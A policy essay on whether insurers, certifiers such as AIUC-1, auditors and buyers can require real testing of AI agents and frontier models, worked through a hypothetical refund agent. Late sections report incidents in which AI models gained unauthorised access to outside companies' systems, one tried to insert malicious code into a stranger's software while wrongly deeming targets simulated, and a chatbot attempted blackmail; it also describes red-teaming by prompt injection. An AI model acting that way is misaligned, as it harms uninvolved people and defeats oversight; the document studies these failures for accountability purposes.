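Broker Dan Burke says in CFO Brew's *AI risks bring new scrutiny to cyber insurance policies* (2026) that cyber underwriters are much more interested in how clients use AI governance frameworks to reduce their risks. Underwriters say in Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* that they now ask how clients govern their models and where their data come from. Chubb, one of the insurers that filed for an exclusion, calls governance "central to insurability", and in a July 2026 flyer it prompts brokers to discuss what evidence of governance insurers expect.

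The example vendor could well have to complete At-Bay's June 2026 application form for technology companies. Its 38 numbered questions cover matters such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), backups, penetration tests and approval of large payments. None concerns AI, the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. The vendor would have to describe its business, but it wouldn't have to disclose how often its agent pays the wrong refund.

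Philadelphia Indemnity asks applicants what percentage of their revenue comes from AI software or services and whether they use generative AI to produce original content, according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*. It doesn't usefully define either term, although an applicant could lose its cover over a wrong answer. The insurer learns how much AI a firm sells, but not how well the firm tests it.

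CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley, a London insurer, ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. But brokers told Sellers that British insurers have no consistent set of AI questions, so brokers must decide which facts to volunteer.

In its *Artificial Intelligence Questionnaire*, Wisconsin's insurance regulator (OCI) asks insurers about their own use of AI, including whether they follow a recognised standard for AI governance. It gives the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as examples.

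Claims about discounts are weaker still. State of AI's *The AI Insurance Application Playbook* estimates that firms with documented AI governance pay 10% to 20% less, a figure it attributes to analysts' projections. Traverse Legal's *AI Governance Policy*, written by a law firm rather than an insurer, warns businesses that applicants who can't support their answers risk exclusions, lower limits or higher prices, and recommends the AI RMF. No insurer appears to have published a discount for using either framework, or a case in which it refused cover because a firm used neither.

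### Cover sold specifically for AI

The closest documented link between a framework and insurance comes from Armilla, a Canadian company that sells AI liability cover on behalf of Lloyd's insurers. Its *From ISO/IEC 42001 Certification to Insurable AI* (2025) describes an arrangement with the certifier A-LIGN, in which Armilla considers evidence from ISO/IEC 42001 audits together with technical tests of a client's AI. Certified firms have the "potential" to qualify for better terms, but Armilla gives no figure. *Let's Build the Market for Insurable AI Together*, Armilla's page for businesses that sell governance services, also mentions lower premiums without numbers. Armilla offers cover of up to $25 million per company.

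Munich Re, a German insurer, makes testing part of the contract in its aiSure policies, which date from 2018. The insurer and client agree on an error rate or accuracy target for a particular system, and Munich Re pays if the system does worse. The example vendor might agree that its agent would get no more than 0.5% of refunds wrong. Munich Re would then have good reason to test the agent before signing, because it would lose money if that rate was unrealistic.

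Testudo took the opposite approach. Before launching, it told Big I that its cover would involve no "invasive" audits, and that it wouldn't yet insure firms that sell generative AI or customise a developer's model. It would therefore have turned down the example vendor whatever its test results, but the shoe chain that uses the agent could have applied. AIUC, whose clients include the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, offers the highest limits of these specialist firms, up to $50 million.

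Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use test results to set prices. An insurer would use tests under normal conditions to estimate how often a system fails, and red-teaming to estimate how bad a failure could be, then adjust for how much the client uses the system. The example vendor's agent handles 120,000 conversations a year. If the vendor tested 6,000 ordinary conversations and found 12 wrong refunds of $40 each, the insurer could expect about 240 wrong refunds a year, worth $9,600.

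The vendor that reads 50 conversations gives the insurer much less evidence. Even if it found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 5%. At that rate the agent would make 6,000 mistakes a year, costing $240,000 at the same $40 each. A cautious insurer would charge for the 5% rate, so better testing could save the vendor money even if its agent was no better. This is a more convincing incentive than a discount for a certificate, though it depends on insurers having staff who understand the tests.

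### Did cyber insurance make clients more secure?

There is little evidence that cyber insurance made clients more secure, though people who expect insurers to improve AI safety often cite it. Cyber insurance began in the late 1990s and took about 20 years to mature.

Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% to clients with excellent security, including multi-factor authentication and good backups. This shows that insurers can price safeguards, but the discounts may only have rewarded firms for security they already had. Insurance covers only 28% of losses in the average breach at an insured business, and 1% to 10% of cyber losses across the economy, so clients had strong reasons of their own to improve security. This makes the insurers' contribution hard to isolate.

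Insurers eventually agreed to expect clients to use multi-factor authentication, but Trout and colleagues argue that they could have done so much earlier, before the surge in ransomware (attacks that lock a firm's data until it pays) that sent premiums up sharply in 2020 and 2021. Competition was the main obstacle, because an insurer that demanded more than its rivals could lose clients to them.

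In a 2025 study summarised by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers largely failed as private regulators. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions and did not consistently hold policyholders to their answers. They may even have helped to finance attackers by reimbursing ransoms.

Nurse, a security researcher at the University of Kent, worked on a more systematic test comparing the questions on cyber insurance applications with ISO/IEC 27001, the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and Cyber Essentials, a British standard. This comparison can show whether insurers ask for recognised good practice, but not whether clients who answered well had fewer breaches. To test that, researchers would need to follow similar firms with and without an insurer's requirement, as Duflo and colleagues did with auditors in Gujarat.

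Trout and colleagues find a more encouraging precedent in anaesthesia. In response to rising premiums in the 1970s, malpractice insurers and American anaesthesiologists began pooling confidential claims, studied what had gone wrong, and wrote guidance. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who followed it. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. This before-and-after fall can't all be attributed to the insurers, because equipment and training were changing too. The insurers also had detailed claims to learn from, which AI insurers mostly lack.

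### The case for rewarding risk management

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' own views, argues that insurers should require good AI governance as a condition of full cover. The authors recommend existing frameworks, including the AI RMF, and suggest lower premiums for firms with more advanced practices. They think this would protect insurers, their clients and the clients' customers. They also cite the 2008 financial crisis, when insurers guaranteed mortgage products they didn't understand without demanding more transparency.

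The proposal is sensible as far as it goes, and better for the example vendor than an exclusion. But it is modeled on cyber insurance and includes the claim that cyber insurance raised standards for everyone, which Schwarcz and Wolff's study contradicts. The AI RMF would also be a poor entry test by itself, because an insurer that asked only about the framework would charge the same premium to the vendor with 50 conversations and the vendor with 6,000 attacks.

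Trout and colleagues expect US courts to refer to the AI RMF, rather than ISO/IEC 42001, when deciding whether a firm took reasonable care, because courts already prefer NIST's free cybersecurity framework to ISO/IEC 27001. If they are right, records organised around the AI RMF could help an insurer defend the vendor after an accident. Those records would help only if they showed reasonable testing, since a page describing a test of 50 conversations might help the plaintiff more than the vendor.

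### The CSIS proposals and their critics

CSIS starts from the same problem but gives government a much larger role in addressing it. It describes insurers as regulating "by withdrawal" because they are excluding AI without first offering cover on stated conditions. It says they do this mainly because they lack information about clients' AI and because one model's failure could hit thousands of clients at once. It makes four proposals.

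The least controversial proposal is an incident database at NIST. Firms would report ordinary AI failures voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses in aviation, while a new law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Insurers could then estimate how often failures happen and what they cost. Even Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers can regulate AI, want regulators to require standardised incident reports.

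A working group of state insurance commissioners and federal officials would meet before the next set of standard exclusions appears. It would recommend how broad exclusions should be, identify what businesses can't insure, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. The declarations would especially help the example vendor, which may otherwise not learn what its policy covers until it makes a claim. They could also prompt more exclusions, as CSIS admits happened when Lloyd's required similar declarations for cyber risk.

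Under a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, AI companies and insurers would pay first, an industry pool would pay next, and the government would cover the rest, much as it does for nuclear accidents. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that if they are right, the government would never have to pay and the backstop would cost nothing. But companies that expect the government to cover their worst losses may take more risks, a concern Trout and colleagues raise about the federal terrorism insurance programme.

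Fathom, a nonprofit that also paid for the CSIS paper, proposed that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems against measurable standards. These licensed verifiers could give insurers evidence that a questionnaire can't. In June 2026 Connecticut passed a law that lets the state license up to five of them in a pilot starting in July 2027. Participation is voluntary, and a successful verification will carry some weight as evidence in a lawsuit.

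Gabriel Weil, a law professor who also contributed to Trout's report, objects to licensed verifiers because AI developers would choose and pay them, just as issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid the credit rating agencies before 2008. CSIS answers that the verifiers would need a public licence, and that the bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would help, but developers would still pay their own verifiers, the arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced. An insurer could avoid much of the problem by choosing and paying the verifier itself and recovering the cost through the premium.

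## AIUC-1, a certificate based on testing and tied to insurance

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from AIUC, a start-up that also sells AI insurance. A vendor whose agent passes the tests gets a 12-month certificate and can buy cover that AIUC arranges. Although one company links the testing to the insurance, the vendor still pays the bill. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including an Anthropic co-founder (Fortune, 2025), and by September 2026 it had raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

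### What the standard requires

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six areas, which break down into 130 controls. Half are mandatory, and the rest are optional, depending on what the agent does. These figures come from *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article by Limebear, an employee of ElevenLabs, which holds the certificate.

The first area, data and privacy, would stop the example vendor's agent from telling one shopper another's address. Security covers attacks such as prompt injection and requires a third party to test the agent's defences. Safety covers harmful, offensive or biased answers and requires testing before release. Reliability has the fewest requirements of these areas, with four, but it matters most for refunds. Two call for safeguards against invented answers and unsafe tool calls (the commands an agent sends to other software, such as a payment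 system), and two call for outside tests of those safeguards.

Accountability covers plans for AI failures, activity logs, checks on suppliers and telling users they are talking to a machine. The last area, society, covers the risk that AI helps with cyberattacks or catastrophic misuse, and its wording is looser. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a firm must "implement or document" guardrails, so a written description might be enough. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, has said this area caused the most disagreement during drafting, because a company buying an agent may not care much whether the agent could help a hacker attack somebody else.

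AIUC revises the standard every quarter. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, writes in its guide *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added a large block for voice agents. AIUC has also added controls for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to other systems. It worked with Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, on separate requirements for agents that write code. The voice and coding requirements would not apply to the vendor's refund agent, so two AIUC-1 certificates can involve quite different tests.

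### From gap assessment to audit

The vendor first decides which agent to certify. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", as the security specialist Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, so the vendor has some freedom over which tools and data flows count as part of the agent. AIUC then compares the vendor's policies and safeguards with the standard and lists the gaps.

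Next, AIUC helps the vendor close those gaps by rewriting policies or adding a filter that checks answers against the shop's actual rules. A certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 may not give its clients such advice. AIUC then tests the live agent by attacking it. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) states that AIUC runs these tests, although Mindgard says the auditor does. Schellman is in a better position to know because it was the first auditor AIUC approved.

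In the last step, an outside auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. The evidence includes production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, which has provisional approval as an auditor. The British standards company BSI also offers the audit, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the company's part as assessing governance, policies, processes and operational controls. According to Limebear, the whole process takes four to eight weeks.

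AIUC bases its tests on a database of things that have already gone wrong. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview with two of AIUC's founders, Kvist gives Air Canada's invented refund policy as an example. Research findings count too, such as experiments in which a chatbot tried to blackmail its user. AIUC combines these harms with known methods of attack, including jailbreaks that people post online. For each harm, the standard sets out the safeguards a firm must have and the tests that AIUC must run. (The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, is an investor in AIUC, and says so.)

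AIUC's *Response to Consultation* works through a case much like the example vendor's. AIUC submitted it to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The risk in this case is that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The firm shows that the agent can call only approved tools (control D003.1), that refunds have a rate or value limit (D003.2), and that it records every call (D003.3). Human approval of sensitive actions (D003.4) is optional. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data, or make decisions outside its job (D004.1).

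This test would give the vendor a record of people trying to make the agent refund more than $50, in place of a promise that it never does. Neither the AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 42001 is that specific.

### What counts as a pass

The final report gives an agent's results, and the buyer decides whether they are good enough. AIUC does not set one maximum failure rate for all agents. Kvist says the standard relies heavily on disclosure because a hospital and a retailer can reasonably accept different risks. AIUC similarly told the Financial Stability Board that banks, rather than assessors, should decide whether results are good enough.

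The founders say that up to 25% of certain kinds of attack succeed in the first round, and that the rate often falls by 90% after the client adds safeguards. A 90% fall from 25% would leave a rate of 2.5%, or 150 successes in 6,000 attacks. The thorough vendor from the earlier example improved by about as much proportionally, from 240 successes to 18, but ended at 0.3%. A buyer therefore needs to know the final rate, because the improvement alone could mislead.

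Some of the improvement may come from patching the agent against attacks the client has already seen. Labenz raised this with the founders, citing a paper in which human attackers eventually got past every defence they tried. Kvist replied that AIUC runs several rounds of testing, adds new attacks every quarter, and has no single rule for when to stop. He said the market decides how much assurance is worth paying for. Cybersecurity testers work the same way, but two agents could hold identical certificates even if their testing stopped at different points.

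Public accounts also don't explain how AIUC grades answers. Payment records make it easy to tell whether an agent paid a refund it shouldn't have, but deciding whether its reply to an angry shopper was misleading takes judgement. A lenient grader would report a lower failure rate for the same agent.

| | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Areas covered, types of attack, and totals for some clients | The full set of attacks run on a given agent |
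| Grading | Some controls and test aims | Who or what grades each answer, and how |
| Pass mark | The buyer judges whether the risk is acceptable | The failure rate at which AIUC or an auditor would refuse a certificate |
| Failed quarterly test | The certificate depends on testing every quarter | How long the firm has to fix the fault |
| Results | The fact that a firm is certified | Failure rates, unless the firm shares its report |

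Mindgard found no published grace period or procedure for a firm that fails a quarterly test, and that gap could hurt a small firm. If the example vendor promised the shoe chain in a contract that it would stay certified, it might not know whether failing one test would mean losing the certificate or only a month of repairs.

A certified firm gets a certificate, a badge for its marketing and a full report. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani says large companies ask vendors for the report before buying, and that insurers can also use its failure rates. Anyone else sees very little. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) gives the version of the standard, the date and a general description of AIUC-1, but no test results.

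### ElevenLabs and UiPath

ElevenLabs has published the most detail of any certified firm. AIUC put its voice agents through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed that the agents were robust enough for business use, but it does not say how many tests the agents failed.

The 5,835 tests average about 417 per category. Even if the agents had failed none of the tests in one category, their true failure rate for that kind of attack could still be about 0.7%. A result like that would be strong evidence for a small vendor's agent, but ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million agents, so a weakness that shows up once in 200 attacks could matter a great deal.

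Most of those agents belong to customers who write their own instructions and connect their own data. ElevenLabs says that agents on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification, and its customers have to do the rest, so a shopper who talks to an ElevenLabs agent can't assume that anyone has tested that particular agent. Limebear gives the example of Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site that took four weeks to certify an agent that answers enquiries. Setting up the tests took less than two hours of its engineers' time. That is encouraging for a company of 60 people.

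UiPath makes software that automates office work. The Cloud Security Alliance listed UiPath's certificate on 26 February 2026. According to UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification*, testers ran more than 2,000 scenarios against three of its products, and Schellman audited its policies and controls. If the scenarios were spread evenly, testers ran about 670 on each product, far fewer than on ElevenLabs' agents. UiPath doesn't publish a failure rate either.

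ElevenLabs's larger total doesn't make it the safer choice. Mindgard notes that these counts include many variations on the same attack, such as one hidden instruction in several languages. Voice agents and document-processing agents also have different weaknesses. For the campsite agency or the shoe chain, a test with 500 attacks on the vendor's refund tool would be more useful than one with 5,000 general attacks.

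### Who pays the claims

AIUC designs, prices and sells its policies as a managing general agent, a firm that runs an insurance programme on behalf of licensed insurers. The insurers pay the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one of these insurers, and PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*, a weaker source, says the cover runs through Lloyd's of London. Both could be right, since Beazley does business at Lloyd's.

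AIUC offers cover of up to $50 million, but ElevenLabs has not published its own limit, its premium or the name of its insurer. The policy covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of a February interview with Kvist. No claim against the policy seems to have become public, but because it is so new, this is weak evidence that the agents are safe.

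A buyer would learn more from the wording of the exclusions than from the headline limit. In the AIUC-led paper, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the company that supplied the model. If ElevenLabs' policy follows that advice, it might not pay when a fault in an outside model makes thousands of voice agents give wrong answers on the same day. ElevenLabs hasn't said whether its policy has this exclusion.

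Dattani has also described cover that, like Munich Re's, pays out when an agreed failure happens, but with the amount fixed in advance. The example vendor could agree on a fixed payment for any week its agent exceeded its refund limit. That would avoid a dispute over who was at fault.

### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, helps clients prepare, runs the tests, issues the certificates and earns money from the insurance. Zeltser reports that the security researcher Zack Korman sees a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement with the credit rating agencies before 2008, and Weil makes the same comparison for licensed verifiers. The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor, as it would for ISO/IEC 42001, but AIUC, rather than a national authority, approves that auditor.

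The founders answer that insurance makes AIUC different from a rating agency. Part of its pay depends on the insurer's profit, so if certified agents cause large losses, AIUC earns less or nothing. Kvist adds that insurers would then stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business.

How well this works depends on the amounts. Suppose the example vendor pays $60,000 a year for certification, which is within the five-to-six-figure range the founders give, and a $30,000 insurance premium. If AIUC's commission is 15%, it earns $4,500 from the insurance, so failing the vendor could cost it $64,500 a year. If AIUC passes a weak agent that then causes a $2 million claim, the insurer would pay the claim, while AIUC might lose only its commission on that policy and some profit share. These figures are invented, but with similar ones, AIUC's direct penalty would be small compared with the certification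 fee.

The threat of losing the insurer is much stronger, because that loss would end the whole business. But the threat works slowly, since claims can take years to arrive and an insurer might blame the first few on bad luck. It also does nothing about vendors that buy the certificate without the insurance, because no AIUC-backed insurer pays for their failures. PowerToFly writes that the auditor has "real skin in the game", but an auditing firm such as Schellman earns a fee and does not carry the insurance risk.

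AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for making AI developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers put their own capital behind their judgement of the risk. AIUC's model partly does this. Its founders often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical products. Those insurers paid for the fires, so they had a direct reason to want strict tests. But AIUC, a start-up, wrote its standard itself and brought the insurers in. Beazley or another insurer could close much of this gap by repeating some of the tests itself, or by refusing to cover any agent above a stated failure rate.

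Certified firms also help to write the standard. ElevenLabs contributes to the voice requirements, and UiPath is a "Founding Technical Contributor". Dattani argues that companies building agents know which safeguards work, and that AIUC also consults academics and the companies that buy agents. Sensiba says the group that advises AIUC includes more than 250 security leaders from Fortune 500 companies. Most technical standards depend on industry experts, so this objection is weaker than the one about money. It would be stronger if a requirement turned out to fit one contributor's product and shut out competitors.

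It is hard to judge how widely companies have adopted AIUC-1, because the number of certificates is much less prominent than the number of well-known advisers. Mindgard mentions Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among companies "signing up early", but elsewhere describes both as contributors to the standard, which doesn't mean they have been certified.

The accounting profession may bring more firms to AIUC-1. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' association that governs SOC 2 reports, announced a joint offering with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Many software vendors already buy SOC 2 reports, so AIUC-1 could become a routine addition. The offering would do more to address the conflict of interest if the AICPA also checked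 how AIUC grades its tests.

### The agent, the management system and the model

AIUC and its auditors present AIUC-1 as an addition to ISO/IEC 42001, because AIUC-1 covers one agent rather than the whole organisation. Schellman, which sells both audits, suggests that firms with mature governance start with ISO/IEC 42001 and firms with strong technical safeguards start with AIUC-1. Limebear draws a similar distinction between AIUC-1 and the AI RMF.

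The example vendor could use the same AIUC-1 test report for all of them. The report would be good evidence for the ISO/IEC control on verification and validation, and for the AI RMF's subcategory on security. A risk register prepared for either of those couldn't replace the AIUC-1 tests, because it doesn't show whether the agent resists prompt injection. Zeltser advises buyers to check for ISO/IEC 42001 as well, since an AIUC-1 certificate for the refund agent doesn't cover the tool the vendor uses to sort job applications.

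AIUC-1 also doesn't certify the developer's model. AIUC has good reason to test the whole agent, because the model alone can't pay a refund, and testing only the model would miss the payment tool, the vendor's instructions and the $50 limit. The founders add that agent companies make more specific promises than model developers, such as resolving a certain share of customer complaints, and have less money to back them. They expect to write standards for models and data centres later. Kvist also thinks the distinction between model developers and agent companies is becoming less clear, because developers now sell agents too, such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

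The drawback of starting with agents is that nobody in the scheme has to examine the model as a whole. If 100 certified vendors build on one model, AIUC will test 100 agents, each for its own job. It may find the same weakness many times and could warn the developer, but it might never find a dangerous ability that none of the agents uses. AIUC-1 does require vendors to check their suppliers, which for the example vendor probably means reading the developer's system card.

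When the developer replaces the model, the vendor is in a better position under AIUC-1 than under ISO/IEC 42001. Under ISO/IEC 42001, its agent could run for 11 months before an auditor looked at the change, while under AIUC-1 the next test is at most about three months away. AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that a new model version should prompt an immediate targeted reassessment. Public descriptions of its own certificate mention only the quarterly schedule, so a careful customer would write this immediate reassessment into the contract.

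## Whether market channels can carry model evaluation requirements

If the shoe chain wants the vendor's agent retested whenever the developer changes the model, it has to write that into the contract, because neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor AIUC-1 guarantees retesting. A contract that only demands "testing" would achieve very little, since the vendor could read 50 conversations and say it had complied.

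### Seven conditions

A model evaluation requirement needs seven things to work. Someone must have enough leverage over the firm that it loses something by refusing the test. The requirement must name a test, or the firm will choose an easy one. It must set a pass mark or require disclosure of the results to whoever relies on them. The tester needs access to the system. The tester must also be competent and independent of the firm. A bad result must have a consequence. And the firm must test again when the model changes, because the old results no longer describe the model its customers use.

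One missing condition can undo the others. Microsoft had plenty of leverage behind its old red-teaming rule, but the rule named no test.

The scores below are for a small firm like the example vendor. "Partly" means the condition holds only in some cases, or only if someone chooses to act.

| Condition | Microsoft's supplier rules | GSA's AI clause | Bank supervision | ISO/IEC 42001 audit | Ordinary business insurance | AIUC-1 |
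|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Named test | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pass mark or disclosure | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Access to the system | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Competent, independent tester | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Consequence for a bad result | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
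| Retest when the model changes | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |

Some of these scores are judgement calls. Microsoft gets a "yes" for disclosure because its suppliers must hand over performance metrics and error ranges, even though the suppliers choose both. The ISO/IEC 42001 audit gets a "partly" for consequences because an auditor could object if a vendor released an agent that had failed the vendor's own criteria. Ordinary insurance scores worst because insurers don't ask for test results on their application forms. Munich Re's performance cover would score much better, since the insurer and the client agree on an error rate, but it is a specialist product.

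GSA's clause and AIUC-1 each fully meet three conditions, and they complement each other. GSA has the leverage and can suspend a product that does badly, while AIUC-1 supplies named tests and a report. A federal agency that asked for the AIUC-1 report would fully meet five conditions. It could meet the other two by having skilled staff rerun some of the tests during the trial period that GSA requires for each new model.

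### The example vendor's agent

A buyer can meet all seven conditions for a refund agent. The shoe chain could put them on one page of its contract. Before launch, a security firm that the chain chooses and pays would send 6,000 attacks to a copy of the agent, all aimed at refunds or other shoppers' data, and hold 3,000 ordinary conversations with it. The agent would pass if no more than 30 attacks succeeded and no more than 15 ordinary conversations ended in a wrong decision about money. The chain would see every result. If the agent failed, staff would handle refunds until it passed. The security firm would repeat the test before any new model went live.

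The chain has a financial reason to insist on this. If testing cut the agent's error rate from 5% to 0.2%, the yearly cost of wrong refunds would fall from $240,000 to $9,600, as in the insurance example. The chain could spend $30,000 a year on that testing and still save about $200,000 a year.

An insurer that covers wrong refunds has the same interest. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has called for tests of models under real-world and adversarial conditions, repeated as the models are updated, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. Insurers do not have to follow this recommendation.

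Buyers could also use their leverage to make vendors get insurance. Armilla's *AI Insurance Becomes a Procurement Requirement* describes large customers whose contracts require AI suppliers to insure against failures such as biased or harmful outputs. Armilla sells this insurance, so it may exaggerate how common the clauses are. The clauses give customers better evidence about an agent only if the insurer tests it before selling the policy. If the insurer relies on a questionnaire, customers get only a better chance of compensation.

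Even in this favourable case, the chain doesn't bear every loss. It loses money when the agent refunds someone who was owed nothing, but the shopper loses money when the agent refuses a valid refund. A thousand wrong refusals of $40 leave the chain $40,000 better off until people complain or shop elsewhere. A chain that wrote its own test could easily check thoroughly for overpayment and barely check for wrong refusals, including those that fall mostly on shoppers who write imperfect English. Shoppers can at least take their business elsewhere, an option that people harmed by a frontier model often lack.

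### How frontier models are tested now

Developers do much of the testing of frontier models themselves and publish selected results in system cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the state of outside evaluation as of December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, so they could send prompts and read answers but could not examine the model's internals or the company's records. System cards often left out the methods and sometimes the evaluators' names. Participation was voluntary and limited to a few developers, and evaluators depended on those developers for access and sometimes for money. Companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders test them again.

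Some testing was better than this. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that a model might sabotage work. OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded a nonprofit in January 2026 to campaign for independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). That gives Brundage a reason to emphasise the gaps, but the paper also credits the developers' better efforts.

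A 2026 case shows both the benefits and the risks of outside help. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real companies or other outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The prospect of outside review seems to have helped, though a second internal search might have found the same incident. But all four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, which shows that an independent tester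 can still make serious mistakes.

No customer, auditor or insurer is publicly known to require any evaluation of this kind. Microsoft accepts an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which doesn't require any particular test, and AIUC tests agents rather than the models beneath them. GSA's clause comes closest. It lets agencies test a contractor's model but doesn't require them to. The federal government's framework for previewing frontier models is voluntary and unpublished. Some large customers may have private contracts that require more, but other buyers can't see or rely on those.

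### What a public tester found

One of the most worrying recent findings about a frontier model came from a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, while AISI was testing models' hacking abilities, some of the models acted against real people uninvolved in the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into someone else's software. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

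The institute then recreated the test in simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. These problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies, so a customer could not be sure of avoiding them by switching developer.

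The institute had some interest in blaming the model, since its test had let the model reach real people. But it had already published a report on the incident and tightened its controls, and it accepts that test environments must prevent harm no matter how a model behaves.

The shoe chain would have had little reason to pay for this investigation, because the person under attack was a software maintainer who had no contract with the developer, the tester or any customer. The institute investigated because studying such behaviour is its job. But it is a research organisation, so publishing a bad result doesn't by itself stop anyone selling or buying the model.

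### Why a frontier developer is a harder case

Weil's essay in AI Frontiers best explains why customers ask too little about harm to strangers. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products, and this works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might hurt. But a frontier model might attack a company that neither built nor used it.

Suppose there is a 1% chance a year that somebody uses a model to cause $500 million of damage to hospitals. The expected loss is $5 million a year, so a test that halved the risk would be worth $2.5 million a year to the public. If the developer has 100,000 business customers, they could fund a $2 million test for $20 each. But almost none of them are hospitals, and each would get the model without paying for the test. A single customer that insisted on the test would end up in a dispute with its supplier, and the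 benefit would go to other people.

Most customers also lack the leverage to insist. If the example vendor pays its developer $200,000 a year and the developer's revenue is $20 billion, losing the vendor would cost the developer 0.001% of its revenue, while the vendor would have to rework and retest its product. Governments and the largest technology companies have far more leverage, but they may not use it to make models safer. GSA's March draft, for example, could have disabled some developers' safeguards.

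A developer may use a new model only to write its own code or run its own research, in which case there is no purchase contract that could require a test. Brundage and colleagues point out that even a model that is never released can cause harm. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which presumably was not yet on sale. An investor, or an insurer that covers the developer as a whole, could still ask about internal models, though neither is known to require tests of them.

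Tests of dangerous abilities are also hard to write into a contract. Testing whether a model helps with chemical weapons requires chemists, and the questions usually have to stay secret, so the buyer can't read the test. The buyer has to accept a summary from someone it trusts, so the tester's independence matters more than it does for the refund agent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish redacted reports and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. That is a reasonable compromise, but a customer would know only that someone had passed the model.

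### What the tests can measure

A buyer with enough leverage would still struggle to find an agreed test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of draft guidance open for comment until March 2026, states that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". In a separate list of open questions, NIST noted that some benchmark results omit error bars and asked when AI systems should be used to judge other AI systems. A contract that requires a score of 90% is hard to enforce if nobody knows whether a model that scores 88% is actually worse than one that scores 90%.

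Measuring uplift is harder still. One common method is to give similar people the same task, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates. Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed without the model and 15 of 100 succeed with it. The apparent uplift is five percentage points, but the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the true effect could be zero or as high as about 14 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point difference, the researchers would need almost 700 people in each group. If the task is a step towards a weapon, they also need a safe substitute for it, and success on the substitute may not predict success on the real task.

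NIST is taking comments on its draft guidance for uplift evaluations, SP 2400-801, until 22 February 2027, so contracts have no final text to cite yet.

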